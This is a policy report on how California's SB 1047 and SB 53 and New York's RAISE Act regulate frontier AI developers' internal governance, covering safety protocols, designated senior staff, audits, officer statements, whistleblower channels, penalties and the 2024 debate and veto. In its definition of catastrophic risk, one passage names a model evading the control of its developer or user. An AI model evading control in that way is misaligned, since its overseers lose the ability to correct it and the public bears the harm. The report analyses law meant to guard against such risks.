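# Internal governance requirements in California's and New York's frontier AI laws, 2024 to 2026

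## What the laws cover and the ways a law can reach inside a company

In 2024 and 2025 the legislatures of California and New York passed three bills to regulate developers of the most powerful AI models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In March 2026 New York passed a fourth, which replaced the text of its first. The bills concern very large harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone make. They also set rules for who in the company is responsible for safety and what procedures the company has to follow.

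The wording of those duties changed quickly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) (SB 1047) would have required each developer to carry out its written safety plan, including by "designating senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53), which requires a large developer to publish a document on how it approaches ten subjects, including "instituting internal governance practices". SB 53 lets a company choose how to organize itself as long as it describes that organization, whereas SB 1047 would have required it to put somebody in charge of compliance.

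New York made the same change within a single law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, also called for senior personnel. The replacement text, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed as bill S8828, calls for a detailed description instead. This report calls the two versions "RAISE as passed" and "RAISE as amended."

### A release decision

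Internal governance means who inside a company makes decisions about safety, who checks it and who is accountable for it, and what procedures they follow. It is easiest to see in the decision to release a model.

A hypothetical developer has just finished training a model, and its head of product proposes releasing it in three weeks. A testing team that does not report to the head of product checks whether the model gives useful help to someone trying to grow a dangerous pathogen. It sometimes does, although the company's filters block most of the requests. The team sends its results to a review committee of senior staff, who judge whether the filters block enough of them. Under the company's rules, the chief safety officer can hold the release. The chief executive can lift the hold, but only in writing and with a copy to the board, and is then accountable for the outcome.

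Much of this could fail without anyone outside the company noticing. The testers' bonuses might depend on the head of product. The committee might meet after marketing has announced the release date. The chief safety officer might hold a power that nobody has dared to use, or the company might have no such officer.

Developers use new models inside the company, for instance to write code, before releasing them to the public, so a similar decision comes up before any release. SB 53 and RAISE as amended require a company to describe how it reviews its safeguards both when it decides to release a model and when it decides to "use it extensively internally".

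### Five legal techniques

The four texts use five techniques to influence a decision like this one. The state attorney general enforces the duties in all four, and the techniques differ mostly in what the attorney general would have to prove.

A *structure requirement* obliges a company to have a particular role, body or procedure, such as the duty to designate senior personnel. The invented developer would breach that duty if nobody held the post, however thorough its testing was. Such a duty is easy to check and, for much the same reason, easy to satisfy on paper, since a company can give the title to someone nobody listens to. The California Legislature apparently saw this problem, since SB 1047 would have had an outside auditor assess the "empowerment" of the senior staff as well as their designation.

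A *disclosure requirement* obliges the company to publish a description of its arrangements. The developer would breach it by publishing nothing, or by leaving out a subject on the list. It would probably not breach it by honestly describing poor arrangements, such as a chief executive deciding every release alone. Publication is meant to have some effect by itself, because customers, journalists, employees and officials can read the document and compare it with others. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 a year after its passage, explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims.

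The *duty to follow the published framework* makes the company's own document binding. If the framework promises that the committee will review every release, and the head of product ships a model without that review, the company has broken the law. The duty is weaker when the framework is vague. A promise that "senior leaders review major releases where appropriate" is hard to break, and the penalty for broken promises gives companies a reason to write them that way. SB 1047 also bound developers to their own plans, but it required them to state the requirements in those plans objectively and in enough detail for a third party to check. SB 53 has no such requirement.

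With an *outside audit*, an independent firm examines whether the company has met its duties. A developer would breach this requirement by not hiring an auditor or by withholding documents the auditor needs. SB 1047 would have required annual audits from January 2026. Auditing a company differs from testing its model, though writers on these bills often group the two as third-party review. Legislators have wavered on both. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, reports that California's legislators added a third-party requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before final passage. New York's legislators dropped one from RAISE after fierce opposition. Neither state's current law requires an audit, although Illinois has since approved a bill with a third-party requirement.

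The remaining technique is a *signed statement by an officer*. Under SB 1047, the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed a statement of compliance each year and sent it to the attorney general. The developer would have breached this duty by sending nothing or by letting a more junior manager sign. The statement would also have had to describe the materials the officer reviewed and the testing that supported it, making it harder to sign without checking the evidence.

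For governance, SB 53 and RAISE as amended rely on the disclosure requirement and the duty to follow the published framework. California law still contains structure requirements, however. Under SB 53, a large developer must run an internal channel through which staff who work on the most serious risks can report dangers anonymously, and it must share those reports with its officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it.

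### The voluntary frameworks that came first

Both states' laws center on safety frameworks, which leading developers had been publishing voluntarily since 2023 under names such as "preparedness" or "responsible scaling" policies. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) write in *The State of State AI Law* that these policies usually explained the levels of risk that a company's models might pose and the precautions the company planned to take. In effect, the company promised to put certain safeguards in place if tests showed that a model could do a certain dangerous thing.

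In May 2024, three months before the final votes on SB 1047, companies made the practice more official by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. CSIS counts 20 signatories and places the commitments among the lightest of the nine sets of rules and proposals it compares. But it finds the same four elements in all nine: the company writes a safety framework, publishes it, assesses the risks of its models and takes measures to reduce those risks.

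No law required any of this at the time. Phillips-Robins and Singer noted in July 2025 that practice varied from company to company and that nothing compelled developers to publish their plans. The California Legislature acted for much the same reason, finding in SB 53 that the major developers had made frameworks an industry best practice but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. New York's legislators included a nearly identical finding in RAISE as amended.

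Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that much of SB 53 codifies practices the major companies already claimed to follow. The duty to publish a framework requires little new work from a company that already has one on its website, and more from a developer that had published nothing. For a company with a published framework, the larger change is that departing from it becomes unlawful.

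### Who the four texts cover

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 1047*. He signed SB 53 exactly a year later, sixteen days after the last Senate vote listed in LegiScan's *CA SB53*. New York's legislature passed RAISE in June 2025, before California's had passed SB 53, and Hochul signed RAISE in December.

| Text | Passed | Governor's decision | In force | Who it covers |
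|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | August 28–29, 2024 | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | Never | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or that fine-tune such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million |
| SB 53 (California) | September 13, 2025 | Signed September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Frontier developers: anyone training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Framework and governance duties: only those with annual revenue above $500 million, affiliates included |
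| RAISE as passed (New York) | June 12, 2025 | Signed December 19, 2025 | Due March 19, 2026; replaced March 27, 2026 | Developers that have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models |
| RAISE as amended (New York) | March 11, 2026 | Signed March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | The same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |

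All four texts use a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations performed in training a model. CSIS traces the use of such thresholds in American bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The important difference is the test paired with the threshold. SB 1047 and RAISE as passed used the cost of training, while SB 53 and RAISE as amended use the company's revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of any business under common control.

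The change brings in some companies and leaves out others. A research lab with few sales counts as a large frontier developer if its corporate group has enough revenue. A young company that has sold very little does not count, even if it has raised billions from investors and spent several hundred million dollars on training. SB 53 still treats that company as a frontier developer, so it must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't have to publish an account of its governance. SB 1047 would have required it to name senior staff. Brookings estimates that SB 53 applies to five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

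The bills differ in how they treat models made from other models. Under SB 1047, heavy fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) created a new covered model. RAISE as passed included models that a developer had made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one or on its output) if the computing cost more than $5 million. SB 53 and RAISE as amended count the original training and all later modifications together and do not mention distillation.

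According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, critics of SB 1047 argued that a fixed compute threshold could eventually cover routine models while missing smaller ones that reach dangerous capabilities through more efficient training. SB 53 keeps the threshold. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

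The texts also define the harms that a company's governance has to guard against. In SB 53 and RAISE as amended, "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight. SB 1047 and RAISE as passed used the term "critical harm" instead. RAISE as passed set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. SB 1047 set it at "mass casualties", without a number, or in some cases at $500 million in damage. A company's procedures for handling privacy complaints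 or biased outputs fall outside all of these definitions.

### The two versions of RAISE

New York's governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then change it through a follow-up law called a chapter amendment. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Hochul signed RAISE with a memo setting out her concerns, and made her signature conditional on such an agreement. The amendment repealed the entire article that RAISE had added to state law and replaced it with a new one close to SB 53. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lawmakers introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, and the second chamber passed it on March 11.

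RAISE as passed was to take effect 90 days after it became law, which works out to March 19, 2026. On March 27, Hochul signed the amendment that moved the effective date to January 1, 2027. The older text was therefore in force, on paper, for eight days.

Many summaries still describe RAISE as passed, before it was amended. Alston & Bird, a law firm, gives March 19, 2026 as the effective date, and Brookings cites penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Neither the date nor the penalties match the amended law, which is the one companies now have to prepare for. References to $100 million in computing costs or the designation of senior personnel also come from the older version. The amended law has the $500 million revenue threshold, the frontier AI framework and the January 2027 date. That date still stood in November, when EconoTimes' *New York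 Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state had opened registration for developers.

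## SB 1047: named senior staff, a binding protocol, audits and a signed statement

SB 1047 never became law, but of the four texts it went furthest in regulating how a company organizes itself for safety. The California Legislature passed the final version, called the enrolled text, at the end of August 2024. Section 22603, which contains most of the governance duties, required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before it started training a covered model, meaning one above the bill's compute and cost thresholds. The developer then had to follow the protocol as written and make senior staff responsible for compliance. Other clauses required an outside audit, a statement signed by a senior officer and a way for staff reports to reach the company's directors.

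### What the protocol had to contain

The bill defined the protocol as documented "technical and organizational protocols" for managing a model's risks over its whole life. The protocol had to state that compliance with it was required to train, operate or possess the model or to give outsiders access to it, so a developer could not have presented it as a set of aspirations.

Section 22603(a)(3) listed nine things that the protocol had to do:

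- (A) specify protections and procedures that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm;
- (B) state its requirements objectively, and in enough detail for the developer or a third party to tell readily whether the developer had followed them;
- (C) identify a testing procedure for judging whether the model, or versions derived from it, posed such a risk;
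- (D) describe how the tests allowed for later changes to the model, such as fine-tuning, connecting it to tools or stripping out its safeguards;
- (E) describe how the tests dealt with the possibility that someone would use the model to make such changes, or to build another dangerous model;
- (F) describe how the developer would meet its obligations under the act as a whole;
- (G) describe how it would put the required safeguards in place;
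- (H) describe the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown;
- (I) describe the procedure for changing the protocol.

Much of this is about testing, but item B probably mattered most for governance because it ruled out promises so vague that no one could tell whether the company had kept them. An auditor can compare a rule such as "the biology team records its results before any outside customer gets access" with the dates in the company's files.

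Items H and I bear more directly on who decides. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and the operation of every copy and derivative the developer controlled, and the developer needed the technical means to do this promptly. Item H required the developer to describe the conditions for a shutdown, but not to identify who would order it or explain what would happen if the chief executive disagreed. Item I had a similar gap. Its wording would have allowed a procedure that let the chief executive alone rewrite the protocol on the morning of a release, although a court might have doubted that such a procedure showed reasonable care. The developer had 30 days to publish a material change, so outsiders might not have learned of it until well after the release.

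None of the nine items called for a general account of how the company made safety decisions, such as its committees, its reporting lines or the person who approved a release. Item F may have required part of that account, because the developer's obligations included designating senior personnel and the protocol had to describe in detail how it would do so. Earlier drafts explicitly listed this duty among the requirements that the protocol had to explain. Even then, a developer could have described a compliance office at length without explaining how the company made release decisions.

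The developer had to review the protocol every year and keep an unredacted copy, with the dates of all revisions, for as long as the model was available plus five years. It also had to publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general, who could demand the full text. The bill allowed redactions only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information.

### The designated senior personnel

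Section 22603(a)(4) required the developer to ensure that it implemented the protocol as written, "including by" designating senior personnel. The designation was therefore only one part of the duty, and a developer that designated a capable person but ignored its protocol would still have breached the clause.

These senior staff were responsible for compliance by employees and contractors who worked on a covered model, or on derivatives that the developer controlled. The sentence that sets out this duty ends with "monitoring and reporting on implementation", and it is unclear whether the senior staff or the company had to do the monitoring. The wording is awkward because in the February draft this phrase was the middle item of a list that ended with "conducting audits", and the legislature later removed the last item without repairing the sentence. The clause also does not specify who would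 receive the reports, so they could have gone to the chief executive or the board, or been filed without being sent to anyone.

The bill did not define "senior", so a vice president might have qualified, and perhaps a head of compliance several levels below the chief executive. It did not specify how many people a company had to designate, so one could have been enough. It did not require independence, so the head of product could have held the post while earning a bonus for shipping on time. It gave the designated staff no right to meet with the board and no power to delay a release. It did not require the company to give their names to the attorney general or the public.

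The clause's practical force therefore depended on what other people would find out about the job.

### The auditor, the signing officer and the staff

The annual auditor had the most direct role, checking compliance with the whole of section 22603. The developer had to provide unredacted material as needed. The auditor's report had to assess the developer's steps to comply, identify any violations and recommend improvements. Section 22603(e)(4)(C) also required a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel".

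The word "empowerment" appears nowhere else in the bill. Section 22603(a)(4) required the developer to designate senior staff, but no clause required it to give them authority. An auditor who found that the person in charge of compliance had no authority would have been reporting a weakness, but not necessarily a violation. The finding could still have hurt the developer, because the bill required it to publish a redacted copy of the audit report and the attorney general could request the full version.

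The bill did not explain how to measure empowerment. An auditor might have asked whether the responsible officer received test results directly, or had ever delayed a training run against the engineers' wishes. California's Government Operations Agency could have settled some of this, since the bill required it to issue binding rules on audits, including rules on auditors' independence. But the deadline for those rules was January 1, 2027, a year after the annual audits were to begin. Until the agency issued them, auditors would have had only the "best practices for auditors" to follow, and few people had audited a frontier AI developer's safety organization before.

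A second named person, the chief technology officer or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance for as long as the model stayed in commercial or public use. The first statement was due within 30 days of the model's release, or of its first use for anything other than training and evaluation. The second trigger would have covered a company that used a new model internally before selling it.

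The statement had to assess the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them even if the company followed it, so reporting compliance alone was not enough. Under section 22603(f)(2)(C), the officer also had to describe to the attorney general the checks made before signing, however limited, and give contact details for any third parties relied on. The bill did not connect this officer to the designated senior personnel, so the same person could have filled both roles, or they could have gone to people who rarely spoke.

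Section 22607(e) required a developer to run an internal process through which its employees, and those of contractors who worked on its models, could report problems anonymously. They could report violations of section 22603 or of any other law, misleading statements about the protocol, and a failure to tell employees about known risks. The developer had to send the person who made the report a monthly update and keep the records for seven years. At least once a quarter, it had to share each report and the developer's response with officers and directors who were not implicated in that report.

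This was the only clause in the bill that guaranteed safety information would reach a developer's directors, and the information did not have to pass through the designated senior personnel. If those people were weak or part of the problem, a test engineer's complaint would still have reached the directors. Staff could also report to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. The bill protected staff who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law.

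The remaining support came from the rules on liability. Several duties in the bill, such as the duty to put safeguards in place before release, required "reasonable care". Section 22606(b) listed four considerations for judging it, which were relevant but not conclusive:

- the quality of the developer's protocol;
- how faithfully the developer had implemented and followed it;
- whether the protocol and its implementation were worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models;
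- how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks.

A company that ignored its protocol would have violated the law, and the lapse would also have been evidence of carelessness if the attorney general sued over a dangerous release. The comparison with other developers would have raised the standard whenever a competitor improved its practice, but it could also have let a company defend a weak protocol by pointing out that everyone else's was just as weak.

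### Penalties and injunctions

The attorney general could sue over any violation, but the available remedies depended on what had happened as a result.

The large penalty for a developer was up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for later violations, based on average cloud prices at the time of training. If that computing power cost $100 million, the developer faced up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one.

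The attorney general could recover this money only if the violation had caused death, bodily harm, harm to property, or the theft or misappropriation of property, or if it constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The harm did not have to be a critical harm as the bill defined it, so one injured person could have been enough. Causation would have been difficult to prove for a governance duty. If a developer had not designated a responsible officer, and an attacker had later used its model to damage a water utility, the attorney general would have had to show that the vacancy caused the damage, perhaps because an officer would have noticed that the engineers had skipped a test. Suing over the skipped test would probably have been simpler.

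Injunctions had no such condition, so if a company designated nobody, wrote a vague protocol or hired no auditor, the attorney general could ask a court to order it to comply, whether or not anything had gone wrong. The attorney general could also seek legal fees and a declaration that the company had broken the law. The bill listed damages too, but a breach that hurt nobody would have left little to compensate. The realistic consequence of a purely internal failure was therefore a court order and legal fees. A company that disobeyed the order would have been in contempt of court, which is more serious.

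Some smaller penalties did not depend on harm. Retaliation against an employee who reported a problem could bring a civil penalty under the Labor Code. Auditors who broke the audit rules intentionally or recklessly could also owe penalties, capped at $10 million in total for related violations. Without any harm, then, a reckless auditor could owe a penalty but a developer that never hired an auditor could not. The penalty clause for auditors also appears to cite the wrong paragraph of the audit provisions. It singles out paragraph (6), which requires the developer to publish the report, but the ban on knowing misrepresentation by auditors is in paragraph (7).

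### How the clauses changed between February and August 2024

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047, from its introduction on February 7 to the enrolled text of September 3. The bill included a duty to designate senior personnel from the start. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as the bill was then called, required developers to implement their protocols as written, "at a minimum" by making senior people responsible, monitoring and reporting on implementation, and conducting audits, "including through third parties as appropriate".

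The February text differed in almost everything around that duty. It would have created an office in the state's Department of Technology, the Frontier Model Division. Developers would have had to send the Division their protocols and an annual certification of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The Division would have published summaries of its findings from those certifications, and it could have added criteria for the protocols through guidance. The public would not necessarily have seen the protocols themselves.

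The February text also let a developer exempt a model from the governance duties, including the duty to designate senior staff, by making a "positive safety determination". This was a determination that the developer could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability. The developer had to certify the basis for it to the Division under penalty of perjury.

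In the spring, the bill extended the penalty of perjury to the annual certification. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March 20 text for an April 2 hearing, mentions perjury only in connection with the safety determination. By April 16, the California Legislature had a text that also required the officer's annual certification to be made under penalty of perjury. That version also contained the internal channel for staff reports, with quarterly sharing among "nonconflicted officers and directors". The February text had no such channel, and the committee's summary of the March text does not list one.

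According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, some critics argued that under the perjury wording a developer could go to jail for any mistake in its safety documents, and the startup accelerator Y Combinator promoted a version of that claim. Perjury requires knowingly stating something false, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. Still, a chief technology officer might understandably have hesitated to sign, given how uncertain the testing of these models was.

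The next large change came in the Assembly, where the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments to remove what was by then called the "limited duty exemption". The committee's analysis for a June 18 hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), opens with an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies argued that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not change this. The committee agreed with the California Chamber of Commerce that developers could hardly judge a model's capabilities before training it. It also thought it made little sense to exempt some models fully when the bill assumed that all models above a certain size were risky. From then on, the bill required every developer of a covered model to have a governance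 program.

The same amendments would have required a developer, from January 1, 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a model. A five-member Board of Frontier Models would have supervised the Division. The committee left the enforcement provisions for later and recorded a commitment from the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to rework them with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. LegiScan lists new versions of the bill on June 20 and July 3.

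Wiener made his last major round of amendments in August. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, attributes them to conversations with industry, academic and open-source groups. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that the amendments removed the criminal penalties for perjury and abolished the Frontier Model Division. The officer's statement would now go to the attorney general. The amendments kept the Board of Frontier Models, with nine members, to approve the Government Operations Agency's regulations and guidance.

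Under the enrolled text, an officer's false statement of compliance was a violation, but it carried the compute-based penalty only if the usual condition of harm or an imminent threat was met. Other state laws against false statements would still have applied. Campus Technology describes the result as civil penalties alone for false statements to the authorities, which makes the text sound stricter than it was.

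LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows that the clauses on governance, audits, the signed statement and enforcement are the same in the August 22 text and the enrolled one. Several of them had changed since the committee's analysis of June 18. An annual audit had replaced the certificate, so outside review would begin two years earlier, but a developer no longer needed an auditor's approval before a release. The senior-personnel clause no longer mentioned audits. The protocol had become a public document, and it now had to meet the standard of reasonable care instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a dangerous model. Brookings thought that this change in standard probably meant less rigor in safety but more legal certainty, because courts have applied reasonable care for centuries.

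| | February 7 | April 16 | Committee amendments, June 18 | August 22 and enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior personnel | Required; audits are part of the same duty | Same | Same | Required; audits are in a separate clause |
| Outside audit | "As appropriate" | "As appropriate" | Certificate before use or release, from 2028 | Every year from 2026, with a published report |
| Officer's annual statement | To the Frontier Model Division | To the Division, under penalty of perjury | To the Division | To the attorney general, with an account of how the officer verified compliance |
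| Who receives the protocol | The Division | The Division | The Division | The attorney general and, with redactions, the public |
| Main penalty depends on harm or imminent threat | No | No | No | Yes |
| Injunction depends on harm or imminent threat | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last two rows show that the conditions for penalties and injunctions were swapped. Under the February text, the attorney general could have sought a penalty for any violation, up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor. A court could have issued an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent threat. By August 22, the penalty required harm or an imminent threat, while an injunction was available for any violation. The penalty was also based only on the cost of computing. These changes greatly reduced the risk of failing to designate senior personnel. Under the February text, a company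 that had designated nobody could have owed millions of dollars even if its model had harmed no one. Under the final text, it could have expected an order to designate somebody, but the order would have come sooner because the attorney general no longer had to wait for a danger to appear.

### How much the bill prescribed

SB 1047 let developers write their own protocols, choose their own tests and decide how to organize their staff. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the requirements "not onerous", partly because the risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. Amendments also made the bill less prescriptive. The February version required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which included official guidance, the practices of comparable developers and the standards of outside experts. The final text only required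 them to consider industry best practices and official guidance. It also dropped the February ban on starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

That freedom was limited. Under item A, the protocol's adequacy depended on a legal duty of reasonable care, not on the developer's own opinion. Section 22603(c) separately prohibited a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could not have protected itself by writing an undemanding protocol and following it exactly, because the attorney general could have argued in court that the protocol itself was too weak.

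The bill's requirements for internal governance in the narrower sense were fairly light. It required a senior person to be responsible, an officer to sign a statement, an outside audit, and a way for staff complaints to reach the directors. It had no rules about who should decide to release a model, or how. A developer with an established safety team could probably have met most of the requirements by giving an existing executive a formal mandate and hiring an auditor. Rewriting its safety policy so that an outsider could check every promise would likely have been more work, and riskier, because section 22603(a)(4) would then have obliged the company to keep those promises.

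## Objections, the veto and the governor's expert report, 2024 to June 2025

No one seems to have publicly opposed the duty to designate senior personnel. Between May and August 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations set out their views on SB 1047 in seven letters and circulars. None of these documents mentions the duty, although it had been in the bill since February.

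The writers did object to other governance clauses: the officer's sworn certification, the outside audit and the internal channel for staff reports. But most of their criticism concerned liability, the choice of models to regulate and the state's power to act before a model had harmed anyone.

### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic came closest to a general argument against regulating a company's internal arrangements. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if amended. It agreed that companies spending more than $100 million to train a model should have to write and publish a safety and security protocol, but it did not want the state to "prescribe or enforce what is in it". Under its proposed changes, the attorney general could have acted before any harm only if a company failed to write, publish or implement a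 protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court would have considered the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

Anthropic said its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting a similar document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. It called such policies "wet clay" and warned that detailed rules could lock the industry into poor practices.

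Anthropic made this argument about tests and safeguards and did not apply it to who should be in charge, but its proposal would have affected that too. A developer with nobody responsible for compliance would have faced little risk of action by the attorney general before a catastrophe, unless its own protocol promised such a person. SB 53 later took much the same approach, requiring developers to publish a document, follow it and not lie about it.

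Senator Wiener granted many of the requests in his August 15 amendments. According to Campus Technology, he said the changes addressed industry leaders' core concerns but did not include everything requested. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the result, based on Calvin's overview of the amendments and a second letter that Anthropic (2024) sent to Newsom on August 21.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | Result in August 2024 |
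|---|---|
| The state does not prescribe or enforce the protocol's contents | Refused: the list of required contents stayed, along with a legal standard of care |
| Very limited enforcement before harm | Partly granted: penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions remained available for any violation |
| The quality of the protocol counts in judging reasonable care | Granted |
| No Frontier Model Division | Granted, though some of its powers moved to the Government Operations Agency |
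| No mention of perjury | Granted |
| Developers publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the Division | Granted, with a copy to the attorney general |
| Less precision about tests before training starts | Largely granted: developers would record specific tests before release instead |
| Whistleblower rules cover only direct employees, and only false statements or breaches of the protocol | Mostly refused: contractors' staff stayed covered but could use the developer's own channel |
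| 15 days to report a safety incident, instead of 72 hours | Refused |
| No customer checks by cloud providers | Refused |

In its second letter, Anthropic placed the new text about halfway between the original bill and its own version. It thought the benefits likely outweighed the costs, but it was not certain. It also described the protocols as flexible policies whose details each company could decide. That was a generous reading, because the bill still listed nine things a protocol had to do.

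Anthropic's main remaining worry about governance was the audit. It feared that the auditors and the Government Operations Agency, which would write the auditors' rules, could together bring back some of the pre-harm enforcement that the amendments had cut.

It also objected that the attorney general could still seek an injunction over any violation. But according to Calvin's overview of the amendments, courts applying existing California law grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. If that is right, an order to fill an empty compliance post would have been harder to win than the bill's wording suggests, because the attorney general would have had to show that the vacancy threatened irreparable injury.

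### OpenAI, the investors and the trade associations

OpenAI opposed the bill and proposed no amendments. OpenAI (2024) argued that frontier models raise questions of national security and competitiveness that the federal government should handle. Its only objection to the safety and security protocols was that state agencies would oversee plans dealing with chemical, biological and nuclear risks. It did not object to what the protocols had to contain or who in the company would be responsible for them. It also warned that companies might leave California. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any business that offered its services to Californians.

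In a letter of May 8, 2024, the Software and Information Industry Association, the California Chamber of Commerce and eight other groups asked legislators to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finish its federal work on AI safety standards, after which the state could consider protocols tied to those standards (SIIA, 2024). The groups also objected to certifying a model's safety under penalty of perjury, arguing that nobody could reach the required certainty. They complained that a company might have to send monthly updates indefinitely to an employee who had reported a problem, even after fixing it. Wiener's amendments removed the perjury clause but kept the monthly updates.

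By late August, the associations' objections hardly mentioned governance. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a circular to legislators dated August 23, acknowledges the change on perjury but objects to holding developers liable for what other people do with their models. It compares this to holding an engine designer responsible for every dangerous car that someone might build around the engine. It also criticizes the shutdown requirement, the customer checks, the compute threshold and the vagueness of "reasonable care". A week later, SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association (SIIA and CTA, 2024) asked Newsom for a veto, arguing that no standards yet existed for measuring the risks of frontier models.

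The investor Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the most developed objection to a governance clause. On August 2, it told Wiener that officers would have to judge which risks to certify and how to describe them, and that an officer who left out a dire but unlikely outcome might face prosecution. The firm conceded that perjury requires willfulness, but it expected lawyers to advise listing every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. It cited research on financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions once disclosures passed a certain volume. It also argued that without standard measures of AI safety, audits would be difficult for both auditors and developers.

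The argument about defensive writing is good and applies to more than sworn certificates. A company that faces penalties for false statements in its published safety framework also has reason to let its lawyers write it.

Wiener denied that the bill dictated safety practice. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, had written to him that the standards it relied on did not yet exist. In his reply of August 11, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he pointed out that developers would need no license or advance approval, although OpenAI's chief executive had recommended licensing to Congress the year before. The bill mainly required developers to test for catastrophic capabilities and take reasonable steps against them, which the largest developers had already promised to do, both to the White House and at the Seoul summit. NIST had also published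 a detailed draft of best practices, and Wiener argued that legislators who waited for complete standards would never legislate.

As Wiener argued, the bill could take in new testing standards as they appeared. But the other side also had a point, because until those standards appeared, a developer would have had trouble knowing what a court would consider reasonable. Neither side discussed whether the same uncertainty affected the choice of a responsible executive.

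### The veto message

In his veto message of September 29, Newsom (2024) criticized the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk environments, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. Finally, he argued that a safety law should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities.

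None of Newsom's objections concerns how a company organizes itself. He does not mention the bill's provisions on senior personnel, audits, the signed statement or the channel for staff reports. He names the Board of Frontier Models when summarizing the bill but does not criticize the board. He agreed with Wiener on the need for written plans, writing that "Safety protocols must be adopted," and he wanted clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also accepted that California might need its own law if Congress did not act.

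The veto message therefore gives no direct reason to leave the senior-personnel duty out of a later bill. Only its complaint about evidence could bear on that duty, and only loosely. A study of how quickly models are improving could help a legislature decide which ones to regulate and how strong the safeguards should be, but it would help little in deciding whether a company needs someone in charge of compliance.

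Wiener's office published his response, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, the same day. He complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and he called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He said he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to change the text. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the influence of the technology industry. Neither suggested that Newsom had vetoed the bill because of its governance clauses.

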